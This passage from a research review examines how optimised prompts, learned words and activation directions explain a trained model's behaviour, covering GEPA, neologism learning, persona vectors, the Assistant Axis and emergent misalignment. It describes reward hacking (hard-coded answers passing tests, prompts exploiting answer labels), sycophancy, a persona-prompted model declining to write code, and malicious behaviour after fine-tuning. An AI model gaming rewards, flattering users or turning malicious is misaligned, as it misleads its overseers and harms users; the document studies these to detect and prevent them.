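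A prompt optimised by GEPA also doesn't need to include instructions for what the executor already does. In an early version of the word task, the user asked for an assessment of each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye". The executor often skipped this self-criticism before any optimisation, so the optimised prompt did not need to recommend skipping it. The researchers fixed this by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. A developer who finds no exploit in an optimised prompt should therefore check whether the executor was already using one before optimisation.

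The optimiser could also miss a very rare exploit because it reads only small batches of replies. In one *SimHack* programming task, fixed answers like those for the grid were much rarer than ordinary faulty programs that passed the example tests, but the fixed answers still came to dominate during reward training. GEPA's batches might never include such a reply, although the optimiser could generate the trick without having an example.

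The starting prompt can also misdirect the search. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) started GEPA from a defective prompt for school mathematics problems, and it lowered accuracy from 23.8% to 13.5%. They argue that the search's diagnoses of failure are hard to inspect. The final prompt is readable, but it contains hypotheses the optimiser generated about what earns reward, and some of them may be wrong.

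### The reward and the trained model

Suppose the company gave GEPA the reward it had used for the short-answer model. Short correct answers would score above long ones, so GEPA might well produce the instruction "Keep answers brief, because length lowers the score." Unlike "I value my reader's time", this identifies the penalty. But it would be a finding about the reward, because GEPA would not use the trained model and would produce the same prompt whatever went on inside it.

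Some evidence suggests that optimised prompts reflect the details of a reward. In the sycophancy task, the prompts often included advice to guide sceptical users towards mental health professionals. This is one way of meeting a broader criterion in the reward for those users, which was that the reply should suggest talking to a human.

Optimised prompts can also show what a test measures in practice. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The winning prompt told the model to output only the final answer and to prefer exact values to decimals. Much of the gain came from matching the format of the answer key, so the prompt is more informative about how answers were marked than about mathematics.

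This makes optimised prompts useful for finding flaws in a reward before anyone trains a model on it. If an optimised prompt includes an instruction to follow hints, a developer can remove the hints from the data. The search may also find a strategy that nobody planned. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) optimised prompts for agents that had a channel for requesting information. The prompts for one Qwen model contained rules for predicting the right decision from visible features of the task, so the agents could succeed without relying on the channel.

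To learn about a particular trained model, Biddulph and Carroll show the optimiser that model's replies as examples. This improved GEPA's results even when they left out the model's reasoning, so the replies alone evidently contained useful information about its strategies. The resulting prompt depends on both the trained model and the reward.

That closes only part of the gap, because GEPA still keeps whichever prompt gets the most reward, whether or not it makes the executor resemble the trained model. If the trained model had picked up a habit that didn't affect its reward, such as opening every reply with a compliment, GEPA would not select for prompts that reproduce it. The prompt could also get its reward through a strategy that the trained model never used. Researchers could check by comparing the two models' replies to new questions, especially ones where different strategies get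 equal reward. They could also score candidate prompts by how well each predicts the trained model's replies, as SALVE does. Even a close match would not show that the trained model's weights implement anything like the written procedure.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which pressures during reward training make a trait more common, rather than explaining the trained model in text. Researchers have to name the trait before they can measure it, but an optimised prompt could suggest candidates.

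### Do the instructions carry over to other models?

An optimised prompt may also reflect quirks of the model that follows it. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) used a version of GEPA to write prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, then tried them on three other models. The tests were multiple-choice science questions and algebra proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. This table shows the share of algebra problems each model solved.

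| Model | Handwritten step-by-step prompt | GEPA's first prompt | GEPA's final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47% | 50% | 61% |
| GLM 5 | 97% | 92% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 50% | 50% |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that the prompts rely on "local" logic, heuristics that suit one model and fail to generalise. Their data is too limited to support this firmly. All their scores are multiples of one thirty-sixth, which suggests 36 problems per test, so DeepSeek's lead over the handwritten prompt would be a single problem. GPT-5.4-mini gained four problems between the first and final prompts, one more than DeepSeek, which had no room to gain more. They call the work preliminary.

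The content of the prompts also doesn't seem specific to DeepSeek. As the search went on, the prompts doubled in length and filled with advice on method, such as when to use Eisenstein's criterion, a standard test for polynomials, and how to avoid common errors in Lean. This advice is true for any model, though it may help only those that don't already follow it.

Agrawal and colleagues found more transfer in their six tasks. They optimised prompts for a small Qwen model and then gave them to GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average score rose by 9.0 points. Prompts optimised directly for GPT-4.1 Mini raised its score by 12.2 points.

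Transfer tests can therefore help interpret an optimised prompt. If an instruction raises the reward for many different models, it probably describes something about the task or the reward. If it helps only the model it was written for, it may be compensating for that model's weakness, and developers should be more cautious about treating it as a description of what the reward would teach another model.

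## When does a text work for reasons other than what it says?

A prompt can work on several models without describing the task, because models sometimes respond to words differently from people. Two Google models give much shorter answers when asked for "a lack answer", although few people would take that as a request for brevity. The phrase comes from *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, in which Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a model new words and asked it what they meant.

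### Teaching a model a new word

A neologism is a newly coined word. In neologism learning, the word is a soft prompt only one vector long, which the user can place inside an ordinary sentence. Hewitt and colleagues worked with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, as follows:

1. They added a word to the model's vocabulary and gave it the vector of an existing word, such as "accurate" or "single".
2. They took 700 questions and added "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. They paired responses that showed the desired behaviour, such as flattery, with the model's ordinary responses.
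3. They adjusted the new word's vector to make the model favour the desired responses, and left the rest of the model unchanged.
4. They asked the model for synonyms of the word, and also gave it twelve open-ended questions about what the word meant. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the twelve answers into one long instruction.
5. They ran a plug-in test, replacing the new word with a synonym or with the long instruction and measuring the behaviour on 100 other questions.

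The score is the share of the gap between ordinary and desired behaviour that a text closes:

(score with the text − ordinary score) ÷ (score of the training responses − ordinary score).

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 787 words, while the training responses for brevity averaged 90. Asking for an "exact" answer reduced Gemma's average to 537 words, closing 36% of the gap.

| Trained behaviour | Learned word | Long instruction | First synonym |
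|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long instructions did nearly as well as the learned words on average, so the model's answers evidently contained useful information. But an instruction can score well without correctly describing the trained behaviour. The instruction for wrong answers told the model to reply with a randomly chosen word or a string of random characters, whereas the training responses came from a model told to give factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. An AI judge rated the answers for wrongness and evidently counted gibberish as very wrong, so this misleading instruction scored higher than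 the learned word.

The word for frequent use of "like" shows the opposite problem. Gemma falsely described such responses as having "a focus on individual elements", but its answers were full of the word "like", and the condensed instruction recommended fillers such as "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini inferred the habit from the wording of Gemma's answers, without Gemma ever describing it. If so, even the 32% reflects Gemini's observation of Gemma's behaviour.

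The synonyms may describe each vector's starting point more than what training changed. The word for "like" started from the vector for "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Asking for an "accurate" answer closes 27% of the length gap, compared with 36% for "exact", so much of the effect of "exact" may have nothing to do with the training.

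*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) is a follow-up on a different model, Mistral 7B, that started both of its new words from "general". The synonyms were more sensible. For a word trained to produce answers under 50 words, the model's synonyms included "brief" and "succinct", along with "momentary" and "fleeting". For a word trained on answers for schoolchildren, they included "childlike" and "simple", but also a made-up word, "poornessily", which the model defined as making things easy to understand. The learned words closed 95.5% and 69.2% of the gap. Because the model and the starting word both changed, we can't tell which change improved the synonyms.

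### "Give me a lack answer"

Hewitt and colleagues made up a word and trained it to produce one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for ten synonyms, it confabulated that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Its list included "no", "absence" and "lack".

They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap to the training responses. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma named three ingredients and added "Repeat." The researchers also tried the phrase on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms, meaning words that seem unrelated to each other to people but have a similar effect on models.

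An odd word in that position doesn't always shorten the reply. "Record", another of Gemma's synonyms, left the average at 42.8 sentences. However, the label "machine-only" is based on the researchers' impression, because they didn't ask other people what a "lack answer" meant. Some people might guess that such an answer should leave most things out.

The result limits what we can conclude from a successful transfer. A transfer shows that the effect doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities, but two models trained on similar text, here by the same company, can share an association that most people don't have. To find out whether people read a text correctly, researchers would have to show it to them and ask what it will make a model do. "Lack" is fairly good at making a model's answers brief, but people probably wouldn't predict that effect.

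### Unreadable prompts

Researchers had found larger mismatches before 2025. Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts to resemble irrelevant text and found this easier with larger models and longer prompts. The words nearest to a soft prompt were therefore no more reliable a guide to its effect in larger models.

Melamed and colleagues found garbled strings that imitate the effects of ordinary prompts and also transfer between models. They optimised 100 of these strings on a model called Vicuna and gave them to other models. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply answered the original, readable prompt. Gemini Pro's replies got the top rating for 75 of the strings, and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. Readable prompts can also work for reasons other than what they say. Melamed and colleagues cite earlier work on prompts that contain worked examples, in which replacing the instruction with irrelevant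 text often did not reduce performance.

*Unnatural language processing* (2023) compares how models handle handwritten and machine-generated prompts internally, and suggests that models have developed a separate pathway for machine-generated ones. Later work explained more about how these prompts work. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, took 208 machine-generated prompts, each ten words or word fragments long, that made a model produce a particular sentence. They deleted pieces one at a time and found that about 20% had no effect. They then tried replacing each remaining piece with 10,000 common alternatives. The last piece of the prompt was almost impossible to replace, and usually formed a natural phrase with the start of the model's output. Some of the other pieces were fillers with many unrelated substitutes, and the rest were keywords with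 only a few substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

Some of these tests gave similar results on natural sentences, which suggests that ordinary prompts also contain words, and perhaps whole clauses, that the model ignores. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) also found that models can understand text rewritten to look like noise, and can learn from instructions in that form about as well as from normal ones. A garbled prompt may therefore work largely through its recognisable pieces.

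### The underdetermination argument

These findings support a general objection to treating a high-scoring text as an explanation:

1. The score depends only on the behaviour measured in the tested situations.
2. Many texts produce nearly the same behaviour in those situations.
3. Some of those texts disagree about what the model would do in other situations, or about why it behaves as it does.
4. Therefore, the score can't tell us which of them is correct.

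Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, because the evidence doesn't determine which theory to accept. The first premise follows from what a score is, and the unreadable prompts and synonyms support the second.

The long instruction for short answers is an example of the third. The original training responses came from a model told, "Be as concise as possible." The instruction that Gemini condensed from Gemma's answers also calls for brevity, but adds that the model should show no empathy and give no opinions. The condensed instruction closed 110% of the gap because the score counted only words, so the result doesn't support the added claim about empathy. If a user wrote about a death in the family, the condensed instruction would forbid even the brief condolence that the original allows.

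The problem is more serious when the rival texts rarely lead to different replies. If the replies visibly differ in 5% of situations, 50 randomly chosen tests will miss every difference about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If they differ in 1% of situations, 50 tests will miss every difference about 61% of the time, and it takes about 300 tests to bring that down to 5%. If they differ only in situations outside the test set, such as conversations with grieving users, more tests of the same kind won't help.

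A more detailed score also helps. Hu and colleagues' loss would penalise an instruction that got the tone wrong, and it favours the true prompt when there is one. The argument is therefore strongest against coarse measures such as word counts, and against texts about causes other than prompts. It also applies beyond text. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found several unrelated activation patterns that track the same preferences, and it doesn't present its own as the only one.

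### Can better tests narrow the choice?

One response is to consider only fluent texts. Melamed and colleagues penalised unlikely wording in their search for prompts that match an original prompt's effects. The resulting prompts matched those effects better than GPT-4's readable guess in 81% of cases, but better than prompts found without the penalty in only 30%. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) instead started its search from a readable sentence. The resulting persona prompts stayed closer to natural language and still steered the models well.

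Requiring fluency removes garbled candidates but doesn't favour true ones. "Solitary" is an ordinary English word, but a reader couldn't infer the frequent use of "like" from it. If the search starts from a readable sentence, a phrase may also survive only because changing it made no difference to the search, in which case it reflects the researcher's first guess rather than the model's behaviour.

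Agreement between repeated runs is better evidence if the runs are independent. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for wrong answers in three slightly different ways, and each time it listed "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro", in that order. These consistent answers missed the meaning, probably because all three questions concerned the same vector, which had started from "single". A more independent check would train the word several times from different starting points, since Khashabi and colleagues note that random starting points lead to different soft prompts for the same task. If Gemma gave the same synonyms for all the resulting words, the starting word could not explain the agreement.

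The judge should be independent too. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a Gemma model chose, from 64 candidate replies, the one whose persona came closest to that of human advisers. A Qwen model's scores for the same choices showed only 28% of the improvement that Gemma's scores showed, and the gap widened with more candidates. Much of the apparent gain reflected Gemma's way of scoring. The experiment selected replies rather than prompts, but a search through hundreds of prompts could exploit its scorer in the same way.

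As with sanitisation, researchers can delete one claim at a time, such as the sentence about empathy, or reverse it. Reversal barely changes the text's topic or length, so it isolates the meaning better than deletion does. The learned words respond to reversal much as adjectives would. When Park and colleagues asked their model for an answer that was not in the style for schoolchildren, it wrote more technically, and an "anti-" version of the word for that style made it more technical still.

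A text that works through its meaning should keep its effect when reworded, but many of Gemma's synonyms fail that test. Most people would take a request for a "detailed" or "voluminous" answer as a request for more text. "Voluminous" raised the average length from 778 words to 953, but "detailed" lowered it to 733. Longer persona descriptions may keep their effects better when reworded. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared giving a model the persona of someone who speaks a language with prompting it in that language. Across three wordings of the persona, 14 of 17 measured differences in language kept the same direction, although their sizes varied.

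These edits can also mislead. Models often handle negated instructions badly, so if negating a text fails to reverse the behaviour, the result may only reflect that weakness. Models also react to details that shouldn't matter. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that irrelevant facts about a persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. This is another reason to compare the effect of each deletion with the effect of deleting unrelated text.

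The most direct answer to the argument is to test the model in new situations where the candidate texts predict different behaviour. One message from a grieving user would distinguish the two instructions for brevity, whereas another hundred trivia questions might not. This test still compares only the texts that someone has thought of, and it can't distinguish texts that predict the same behaviour everywhere but attribute it to different causes.

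### Do persona prompts carry over to other models?

How well a persona text predicts behaviour might vary between models. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 57 attributes, such as age and tolerance for risk, in seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed one attribute in the prompt and measured the change in the log odds of choosing option A over option B. If making a persona more adventurous raises the probability of A from 50% to 75%, the log odds rise from 0 to log 3, or about 1.1.

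They first asked how post-training changes these effects, and found that the change was uneven. The first stage of post-training strengthened most effects in a model called OLMo-3, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. If post-training simply made a model more responsive to personas, multiplying every effect in the base model by one number would predict the effects after training. In six of the seven models, separate multipliers for each attribute and task, estimated from 181 questions, predicted the answers to 45 new questions better than a single multiplier did, but the improvement was statistically reliable in only two.

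The pattern of multipliers didn't carry over well from one model to another. In 40 of 42 combinations, using one model's pattern to predict another, with only its overall strength adjusted, did worse than using a single multiplier for everything. When the prompts were reworded, estimating the multipliers again worked better than reusing the old ones in all six models tested.

These results concern how training changes persona effects, but the effects themselves transfer better between models. Predictions made directly from another model's persona effects typically accounted for 47% of the squared size of a model's effects, compared with 62–79% for predictions from its own base version. In an earlier study, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas changed the models'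 answers more than the paraphrases did, and some measures of persona behaviour generalised across models.

Models can still respond very differently to the same text. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave two models a research librarian's biography that didn't mention programming, then asked them to write code. Claude Opus 4.8 said in 55 of 60 replies that it was a librarian or not a programmer, and 12 replies contained no code. The share of test cases its code passed fell from 92% to 67%. GPT-5.5 never said this, and its share fell only from 97% to 95%. The researchers decided to count these remarks after noticing them, so this part of the study is exploratory.

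The librarian differs from "lack" because a person can easily see why a librarian might decline to write code. The text affects Claude through its ordinary meaning, but a reader couldn't tell from it which of the two models would refuse. Part of the difference between the models may come from how strongly developers trained each one to follow system prompts. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that, among six models given an expert persona, those more optimised for system prompts lost more accuracy on a knowledge test and gained more on safety tests.

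An optimised prompt that helps one model can harm others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's optimised prompt produced the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven other models worse at chess puzzles. Another model's prompt improved all seven others. A large gain on one model is therefore weak evidence that a prompt contains generally useful advice.

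A text's effect can also almost disappear within a single model when other text surrounds it. Zhou and colleagues added single traits to full persona profiles and found that, in base models, a trait kept only 2–10% of the effect it had alone. Testing each sentence of a long self-description separately could therefore greatly overstate how much each one contributes to the effect of the full description.

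Traits that come from fine-tuning may spread more regularly. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how often models showed a trait on material like their training data and how often they showed it on other material. Plotted against each other, the two rates fell on roughly the same curve for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this curve, but training only the later layers could reduce the spread of unsafe behaviour. Developers might therefore be able to forecast how widely a trained trait will appear in a new model, even if they still have to test how a persona text affects that model.

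## What do explanations from model internals add?

A persona text that makes one model refuse to write code may have almost no effect on another, and its wording can't explain the difference. Researchers can look for the explanation in the models' activations. They measure what a text or a round of training changes there, then undo the change to see whether the behaviour disappears.

### Computing and testing a direction

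The activation pattern for a trait such as sycophancy is a difference between two averages:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Two flattering replies have the activations (5, 6) and (3, 4), and two neutral replies have (2, 0) and (0, 2). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference, v, is (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8).

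The projection of an activation (a, b) on this direction is 0.6a + 0.8b. It is 6.4 for the average flattering reply and 1.4 for the average neutral one. Researchers can change it in several ways:

- **Adding the direction.** The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2. Adding v turns it into (5, 5), with a projection of 7.
- **Removing it.** Subtracting 7u from (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6), with a projection of 0.
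- **Resetting it to normal.** Subtracting 5.6u from (5, 5) leaves (1.64, 0.52), with the neutral average of 1.4.

Removing the direction and resetting it both test whether the model's own flattery depends on it. Resetting is a smaller change, because even neutral replies have a positive projection onto the direction.

The subtraction that produces v cancels whatever the two groups of replies share, such as their subject matter, but keeps every consistent difference between them. If considerate replies also tend to be short, a direction labelled "consideration for the reader" will partly represent brevity. Subtracting it from the short-answer model could then lengthen the answers even if consideration played no part in making them short. Researchers would need to compare considerate and inconsiderate replies of equal length.

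### Persona vectors

Anthropic's researchers automated this calculation. Their program takes a trait's name and description, generates prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite, and computes the difference, which they call a persona vector. The researchers worked mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they added the "evil" vector, the models began talking about unethical acts.

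The researchers also wrote system prompts that encouraged or discouraged each trait to different degrees. The activity of a trait's vector before the reply began predicted how strongly the reply would show that trait. This measurement changes with the prompt, unlike a fixed self-description such as "I rarely flatter people".

Subtracting a vector after training made the models less capable, so the researchers also tried adding it during training. They reasoned that if they supplied the "evil" shift themselves, the model would not have to learn it to fit bad training data. Adding the vector limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The result is also evidence that the shift is involved in how bad data changes a model's character, since supplying it would not otherwise have helped.

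Persona vectors can pick out harmful training data that a reader would miss. Some requests for romantic roleplay strongly activated the sycophancy vector, and examples of a model answering a vague question promoted hallucination. A language model asked to look for bad examples didn't flag these.

### The Assistant Axis

The same subtraction can describe a whole character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. Five system prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role. The researchers discarded replies that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations of the rest. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation when it behaves normally minus its average across the roles.

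This contrast assumes that the Assistant differs from all the other roles in some uniform way. Lu and colleagues therefore also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most from one another, without using the Assistant's replies. Its cosine similarity with the axis was above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model (1 means the same direction). Consultants and reviewers were at one end, and bards and ghosts were at the other.

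Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to identify fully with an assigned role. When the researchers told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its name as Qwen. After steering, it gave its name as Alex Carter and described itself as a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

The researchers then tried to keep models in character with a method called activation capping. It sets a minimum projection τ and changes only the activations that fall below it:

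h ← h − u × min(projection − τ, 0).

With the u from the invented example and τ at 3, the activation (2, 1) becomes (2.6, 1.8), which has a projection of 3, while (5, 5) is unchanged. Before capping, prompts that told the models to play a harmful character led to harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same questions without those prompts. Capping reduced the harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these same tests to choose the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds, so the effect on new prompts may be somewhat smaller.

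Models also moved along the axis without any such prompt. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the Assistant when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away when the simulated user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss whether AI systems are conscious. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that they had discovered a new kind of mind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously. Even an accurate description of the Assistant's character would not have shown when the model was drifting away from it.

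The axis is less informative about which character the model has adopted. The model's position on the axis in the first turn of a conversation had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it answered harmful questions in the second, which accounts for about 15–27% of the variation. The "angel" and "demon" characters are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The projection measures only distance, so we still need something like a persona text to distinguish the two.

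The experiment also supports part of the persona selection model, the claim by Marks and colleagues that post-training draws on characters from pre-training. When the researchers ran the Gemma replies through Gemma's base version, they found nearly the same main directions. Adding the axis to base models made them more likely to complete "My job is to" in the voice of a therapist or consultant.

### Features linked to emergent misalignment

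Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis both start from a contrast that researchers chose. A sparse autoencoder instead finds directions first, and researchers then work out what each one represents. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, built a dictionary of 2.1 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 64 active on each word or word fragment. They used it to study why training on bad advice in one field made the model malicious in others:

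1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.
2. They recorded its features on 44 open-ended questions before and after, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each feature to the original model and measured how many answers became malicious. They adjusted the strength of the most effective features so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
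4. They examined the texts that most strongly activated the ten features with the largest effects.

In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the most effective feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. Subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment after training on insecure code, but reduced it less after training on bad legal advice.

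The feature's rise also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in this set. Weckauff and colleagues' Qwen model, by contrast, described itself as aligned after training on insecure code. The two experiments used different models, but they suggest that internal measurements could help identify misalignment that self-descriptions miss.

The persona explanation of emergent misalignment requires that a malicious character make the training answers more probable, but nobody had measured how much more. To address this, Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model then predicted each dataset. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce the model's prediction error by strengthening this feature.

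The feature could also give an early warning. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, its activity rose once 5% of the data was bad, but the model gave no malicious answers on their test until bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

Later work showed that the first explanation, that training strengthened a toxic persona, was correct but incomplete, because training had also weakened the Assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that had become less active. The feature whose activity fell most is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought both malicious and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. Subtracting such features from the original model usually did much less to make it malicious.

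Selecting features by how much their activity changes can also miss important causes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of a bad answer compared with a good answer to the same prompt. The top 100 features by this estimate included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by change in activity. The strongest feature increased misalignment by 53%. It was also the strongest in a separate case, where a model validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. There it increased the behaviour by 40%. Few people would have guessed this shared cause from descriptions of the two behaviours.

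### Two explanations of subliminal learning

Researchers can also use either text or activations to explain the same event. Hu and colleagues explain subliminal learning by recovering a sentence about loving cats from the teacher's numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, by Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and colleagues, explains it with a vector. They argue that the cat prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, that this shift influences the numbers, and that training on the numbers gives the student a similar shift.

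They computed the teacher's vector by subtracting its average activation under a neutral prompt from its average under the cat prompt. For the student's vector, they compared the model before and after training, using the neutral prompt both times. The two vectors became steadily more alike during training. In students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

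Blank and colleagues intervened on both vectors. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, with the cat prompt still in place, prevented nearly all of the transfer. Resetting the student's activations along its own vector to the original model's values removed over half of its new preference. The vector is clearly a cause, though they don't claim it is the only one.

This account makes predictions that a recovered prompt doesn't:

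- **Which traits transfer.** For 16 animals, how well the teacher's vector could steer the original model predicted how strongly the student would acquire the preference, with a correlation of 0.75. Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. "You love raccoons" is as clear an instruction as "You love cats", so the wording gives no hint of this difference.
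- **Which models can learn from each other.** A vector usually helped a model to predict numbers from its own teacher. OLMo's vectors made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse, which helps to explain why the teacher and student normally need to share a base model.
- **What else can transfer.** Students also picked up random vectors, which had no recognisable effect on their behaviour. There may be no sentence that describes such a vector.

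The training algorithm also mattered. Plain gradient descent, which applies the same step size to every weight, fitted the numbers about as well as other algorithms but didn't transfer the preference, because a few weights with very large updates obscured the weak signal from the teacher's vector. Algorithms that scale each weight's update separately avoided this. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) develops the idea by treating the student's task as recovering the teacher's vector from noisy data. A correction called Fisher whitening, which adjusts for directions' different effects on the output, substantially improved the recovered vector.

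One advantage of the text-based account is that it can name the trait when nobody knows what to look for. Blank and colleagues, by contrast, needed the cat prompt to compute the teacher's vector. An auditor could compute the student's vector without that prompt, but the result would be an unlabelled list of numbers.

The text-based account also fits Hu and colleagues' emoji experiment better. Emojis helped Llama students acquire animal preferences, but they couldn't have affected the teacher's vector, which depends on the teacher and its prompt. A weak teacher vector therefore can't be the whole reason those students failed earlier.

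These accounts are compatible if the prompt produced the vector and the vector then influenced the numbers. Researchers could test this link by giving a recovered prompt to the original model and comparing the resulting shift with the teacher's vector. The most interesting prompt to test would be the one about cats that LARGO recovered from an owl-loving teacher. If it produced nearly the same shift as the true prompt, a recovered prompt could name the wrong animal and still closely match the true prompt's effect inside the model.

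### Prompts that move an internal direction

Researchers can also choose a direction first and then search for a text that moves the model along it. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, by Harshvardhan Saini, Yiming Tang and Dianbo Liu, introduces two such methods. RESGA uses a difference of averages, as persona vectors do. SAEGA builds its direction from the 20 dictionary features whose activity differs most between examples with and without the trait. Both then search for a short prompt *t* that maximises

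f(t) = −(e(t) · v) ÷ |e(t)|,

where e(t) is the activation at the end of the prompt, e(t) · v multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and |e(t)| is the activation's length. With v at (3, 4), a prompt that leaves the activation at (4, 5) scores about −5.0, and one that leaves it at (4, −3) scores 0. A further term penalises improbable sequences of words.

This table shows how often three small models preferred the answer that agreed with the user's stated opinion. The researchers aimed for 50%, which would mean no tendency to agree or disagree.

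| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Handwritten instruction | 70.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Steering with the vector | 54.5% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| RESGA prompt | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% |
| SAEGA prompt | 49.8% | 50.0% | 70.7% |
| Prompt found with a random direction | 74.1% | 84.6% | 81.5% |

The last row shows that the choice of direction matters, since the same kind of search achieved almost nothing with a random direction. Saini and colleagues describe the behaviour under SAEGA as statistically indistinguishable from random choice, so a score of 50% doesn't show that the model has begun to judge the questions on their merits. They checked that the prompts did little damage to the models' ability to predict ordinary text, but this doesn't test whether the models' opinions were well founded.

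The strongest prompts are often incoherent. One that RESGA found for reducing Llama's sycophancy reads "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," which has no obvious connection to sycophancy. Some prompts also exploit the answer labels. The sycophantic answer was often labelled "(A)", and certain prompts included the letter "B", which made the model more likely to copy that letter. Such a prompt can improve the score without making the model less deferential to users.

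Searches that started with an ordinary sentence produced more readable prompts, but even the wording of these prompts doesn't explain their effect. "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" gave an error rate of 71.2%. The search changed it to "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which gave 51.7%. A reader would probably expect the two to work about equally well.

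Effective prompts can be coherent, though. The researchers also tested ProTeGi, in which GPT-4o criticises a prompt in words and rewrites it. Its average error across all three models and three traits was 47.4%, close to RESGA's 45.8% and SAEGA's 46.4%. The odd wording may therefore come more from a search that swaps individual word fragments than from how models represent sycophancy.

### Where internal explanations can go wrong

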